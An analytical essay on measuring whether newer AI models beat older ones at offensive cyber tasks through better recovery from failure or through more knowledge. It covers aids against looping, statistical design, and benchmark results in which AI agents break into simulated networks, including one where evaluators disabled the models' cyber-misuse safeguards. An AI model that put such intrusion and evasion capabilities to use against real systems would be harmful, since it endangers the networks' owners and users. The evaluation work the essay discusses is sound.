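An aid against repetition changes the agent's behaviour directly. For example, the scaffold can refuse to run a command that has already failed and prompt the agent to choose another. If a looping model's score then rises, repetition was lowering it. Blocking repeats in Gumaan's small model did not raise its success rate, so its looping was probably caused by some other problem. To explain a gap between two models, an evaluator has to test both with and without the aid.

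Fan and colleagues came close to testing this with CyberEvolver, whose rewritten scaffolds narrowed the gap between two models. But the rewrites also added specialist notes and rules for dealing with the target, so the weaker model may have gained knowledge as well as a better response to failure.

An evaluator can also copy the old model's failed attempts and have both models continue them. The old model has to continue too, because some of its failed attempts would have succeeded with a second chance. If the new model succeeds on 28 of 80 failed attempts and the old one succeeds on 8, the new model's advantage is 20 attempts.

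The evaluator should repeat this with the new model's failures, because the old model's failures are all situations that the old model handled badly. A model that takes over another model's work might notice a mistake it would have missed in its own, or it might continue a sequence of identical requests. The new model might also recover more often only because it interprets the error more accurately.

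Supplying a missing fact can test for that difference in understanding, but the result depends on which fact is supplied. If the evaluator tells both models which format the export feature expects, neither will get the format error, and the new model's lead on that task may disappear, whether it already knew the format or worked it out from the error. A better test supplies only what an agent needs to understand the error, such as a general note on what parsing errors mean and where programs define their formats. If the old model then goes back to the source code, it probably lacked that knowledge. If it still resends the request, it had some other problem. In ProjectDiscovery's audit, one agent named the right technique three times and did something else each time, so a note would probably not have helped it.

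Fresh tasks prevent a model from recalling or looking up a solution. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's benchmark results, reports that Astra scored 100% on the public ExploitBench and 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Recall may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit. Comparing two models on the same fresh tasks avoids this problem. If the newer model's lead is as large on fresh tasks as on equally difficult old ones, recall of solutions probably isn't the cause, though general knowledge of how software breaks still could be.

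### A two-by-two example

Suppose an evaluator tests an old and a new model, each with and without an aid against repetition, on 100 tasks in each of the four conditions:

| | Without the aid | With the aid | Gain from the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| New model | 45% | 48% | 3 points |
| Gap | 25 points | 8 points | 17 points |

The aid narrows the gap from 25 points to 8. This is consistent with the new model being better at recovering from failure, since an aid against repetition should most help a model that can't break out of loops by itself.

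It could also be luck. If the four conditions are independent, the standard error of the 17 points (the typical size of the chance error) is

√[(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.48 × 0.52) / 100] ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 36 points and so includes zero. The original gap of 25 points has a standard error of only 6.4. The evaluator can therefore be confident that the new model scores higher and still not know why. With independent conditions, an evaluator would need about 240 tasks in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 17 points.

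Pairing by task can reduce that number a lot. If each condition uses different tasks, one of them may get an easier set by luck. If all four use the same 100 tasks, the evaluator can look at how the aid changed the result on each task, and differences in difficulty largely cancel out. For example, the aid might let the old model solve 22 tasks that it had failed and make it fail 2 that it had solved. For the new model, those numbers might be 6 and 3. The four scores are the same as before. But if the aid's effects on the two models are unrelated from task to task, the standard error becomes

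√[((0.24 − 0.20²) + (0.09 − 0.03²)) / 100] ≈ 0.054.

Here 0.24 and 0.09 are the shares of tasks on which the result changed, and 0.20 and 0.03 are the net gains. The interval now runs from roughly 6 to 28 points, which excludes zero, and about 80 tasks would give the same 80% chance of detection. Pairing helps because some tasks are harder than others. It would make no difference if every task were equally hard and each result were a matter of chance. Running each task several times also reduces the error by averaging out luck within the task.

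The tasks must produce different scores across the models, or there will be no gap for an aid to narrow. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that all the models in tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen scored near the maximum against a planted flaw, and all nine scored zero against a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library.

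### What the aid may and may not do

The aid must not add knowledge. Suppose it blocks the repeated request but also includes advice to check the format in the source code. The old model would probably gain more from this advice because it has less knowledge. The gap would shrink, and the evaluator might mistake a difference in knowledge for a difference in recovery.

Extra budget causes a similar problem. If the aid restarts a looping agent with a full token allowance, the old model, which loops more, gets more tokens than the new one. The evaluator should give every condition the same total token budget and count the aid's tokens against it. A model that stops looping will then have more tokens left for other ideas, but that is part of the benefit of not looping.

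Any interruption might help by prompting the agent to reconsider its plan. An evaluator can check this with a dummy aid that interrupts just as often, with a message of the same length, but at moments unrelated to repetition. If the old model also gains 20 points with the dummy aid, the improvement didn't come from blocking repeats.

The evaluator should also check what the agent does when the aid stops it from repeating itself. It may switch to random guesses, some of which succeed. In that case the 17 points would reflect what the agent lost by looping, and the remaining 8 might include the new model's better use of errors, since blocking repeats can't teach a model to learn from them.

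The new model may also gain little from the aid because it rarely gets stuck in the first place. Suppose the transcripts without the aid show the following:

| | Solved without a serious obstacle | Met an obstacle | Recovered and solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| New model | 30 | 70 | 15 |

The old model recovers from 1 obstacle in 9. If the new model recovered at that rate, it would still solve about 38 tasks instead of 45. By this calculation, better recovery accounts for about 7 of the 25 extra solves, and meeting fewer obstacles for about 18. If the old model instead recovered at the new model's rate, it would solve about 9 more tasks. Both estimates of the effect of recovery are well below 17, because the aid also narrows the gap on tasks where the new model never met the obstacle that trapped the old one.

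These figures depend on the two models facing about equally hard obstacles. If the new model meets only the hardest ones, the calculation understates how much its recovery has improved. Having both models continue the same failed attempts would help correct for this.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's tests

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two models on three sets of tasks. The last three rows of this table come from a set of 22 short challenges, each of which tests a single skill:

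| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

CyScenarioBench is the most relevant test here because Irregular designed it to cover whole attacks, including planning, adaptation and recovery from failures. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of its ten scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before.

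The results look like what one would expect if Astra had mainly become better at recovering from failure. Agents are likely to reach several dead ends on a long task but have few failures to recover from on a short one. The results also fit Irregular's earlier view that models often chose the right commands but couldn't work out how to change course when an approach failed. At that time, the newest models were just starting to recover from simple dead ends.

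But a model that makes fewer mistakes would produce the same results. Suppose a scenario has 21 steps and the agent has to complete all of them. An agent that completes each step 94% of the time finishes the scenario with probability

0.94^21 ≈ 27%.

If its success rate per step rises to 97.5%, the probability becomes

0.975^21 ≈ 59%.

The step count and rates are invented to match Irregular's scores, but they illustrate how a gain of 3.5 points per step can more than double the score on a long test, even though it would be hard to see on a short one.

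The gain per step could come from better recovery or from fewer mistakes. An agent that makes a serious mistake on 10% of steps and recovers from 40% of those mistakes fails 6% of steps. It could reduce that to 2.5% by recovering from 75% of its mistakes. If it instead made mistakes on only about 4% of steps and still recovered from 40% of them, its final score would be the same.

Astra's gains on short tasks are small partly because there was little room to improve. Sol already scored 94% on network attacks, so Astra could gain at most 6 points, and it gained all 6. Astra eliminated all of Sol's failures in two of the three single-skill categories, but only about 44% of them on CyScenarioBench. By that measure, Astra improved more in those two categories than on the long scenarios, although the table seems to show the opposite.

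The flat evasion scores are harder to interpret. Astra solved 20 of the 22 short challenges at least once, and since it never failed in the other two categories, both unsolved challenges must be evasion tasks. One might expect a general improvement in recovery to help at least a little, but an agent can recover only if it notices that something has gone wrong and gets another chance. An agent that sets off a silent alarm may not notice, and may not get another chance. So the flat scores might mean that Astra's recovery hasn't improved much, or that evasion tasks leave little opportunity to recover.

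Long scenarios also test abilities other than recovery. Irregular said earlier models lacked long-term planning and the ability to keep track of the network, as well as recovery from errors. An improvement in any of these could raise the CyScenarioBench score. The benchmark has only ten scenarios, so a few could account for most of the rise. Three scenarios going from never solved to always solved would add 30 points. Irregular doesn't give a result for each scenario. It also doesn't state the scaffold or token budget, so readers can't check whether the set-up suited one model better.

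### Real systems with no planted flaw

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* is closer to a test on fresh tasks. Agents attack real products, such as phones, databases and web services, with many of the products' normal defences in place. Irregular fixes the goal, the starting position, the tools and the budget. It plants no flaws and doesn't tell the agent where to look. The agent proves success by recovering a hidden value that it can reach only by achieving the goal. Some challenges use old product versions with publicly known flaws, and Irregular marks these separately because they test a different skill.

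Products change as their makers fix flaws, and new flaws become public. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same snapshot of the benchmark and at the same time. It used one snapshot for Astra and Sol.

The difference between 34 and 86 solves is far too large to be luck if the challenges are independent. But they may not be, because the suite combines various systems with various goals, and one newly found flaw in a database might let an agent solve several challenges. The 52 additional solves could then come from fewer than 52 discoveries.

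Irregular also predicted how difficult each challenge would be before any model attempted it:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did about equally well on the first three difficulty levels, which is odd. The difficulty predictions may have been inaccurate, which would be understandable because nobody knew a solution in advance. Astra's higher score on Hard than on Medium challenges also suggests this. Alternatively, something other than difficulty may have stopped Sol, such as looping or giving up early. That would support the recovery explanation, and Irregular could check Sol's transcripts for this behavior.

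Irregular also records partial progress, which would help more than the final scores do. On one phone, Irregular installed an app with a distinctive name that a web browser should not be able to see. If the name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably got past a barrier, even if it never reaches the goal. With these records for both models, Irregular could count how often Sol found a flaw and then got stuck. Most of the failures in ProjectDiscovery's audit were of that kind.

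Astra's successful runs were also substantially cheaper than Sol's at the same assumed price per token, so they used fewer tokens or a cheaper mix of token types. Astra may have abandoned failing approaches sooner, or it may have tried fewer of them. In one phone challenge, it tested its attack on data belonging to an app it controlled before trying it on the target message. An agent that practises this way fails mostly during practice, so an evaluator who counts only failed actions against the target would miss much of its recovery.

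### Zero Energy

The difference between Sol and the Astra models was even larger on AISI's Zero Energy range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts the new range with The Last Ones, which was weakly defended and had a planted route. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

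The agents started on a machine with network access but no login details for the company's systems. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research division, and they received no other guidance. AISI had turned off their internet access.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one other run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

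GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, Engadget reports. The older GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429 per solve. Both models succeeded on every run they completed, so they differ only in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra may have wasted less effort on failed ideas, but it would also do better on both measures if it just generated text faster and cost less per token.

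These runs provide some of the best evidence of adaptation, since the agents had no planted route to follow and no internet access to look up a solution. According to AISI's technical report, they tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools. Repairing a tool is a particularly clear example of adaptation, because the agent has to notice that the tool has failed and work out why.

Even so, the gap between Sol and the Astra models could have come from one piece of missing knowledge. The attacks drew on specialised skills, such as cryptography. If Sol lacked one that every workable route required, it would have failed every time, however well it learned from its errors. The range also tests only one network. Twelve successes in twelve runs show that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve this network reliably (its true success rate is probably at least 78%), but they are weak evidence of how it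 would do on a different one.

The misconfigured router complicates the comparison further. It let the agents disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI described this as unintentionally starting from a position of "assumed compromise". Sol attacked the same range, but if it didn't notice the opening, it faced a harder network than the Astra models did. AISI plans to isolate the network better and to test agents starting both outside and inside it, which should help separate skill at getting in from skill at what comes afterwards.

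The range had automated protection on its machines but no human defenders and no AI responding to incidents. Failed experiments therefore had few consequences for the agents beyond lost time and tokens. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team and don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

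Several other conditions made the test less realistic. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. A set of Windows protections for stored login details was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. On the other hand, Help Net Security reports AISI's view that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results, which AISI treats as a minimum.

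AISI could use Sol's failed runs to test the recovery explanation. It could save the state of the network at the point where each run stalled, then let Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra continue from identical copies. Even if every continuation cost as much as a typical full run, ten with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $1,700. AISI could also give Sol general notes on the relevant protocols and cryptography, without saying how they applied to this network. If Sol then succeeded, missing knowledge would be the likely reason for its earlier failures. If Sol still failed while GPT-6.2 Astra often finished the stalled runs, better recovery would become more plausible, although GPT-6.2 Astra's advantage might still come from knowledge that the notes left out.
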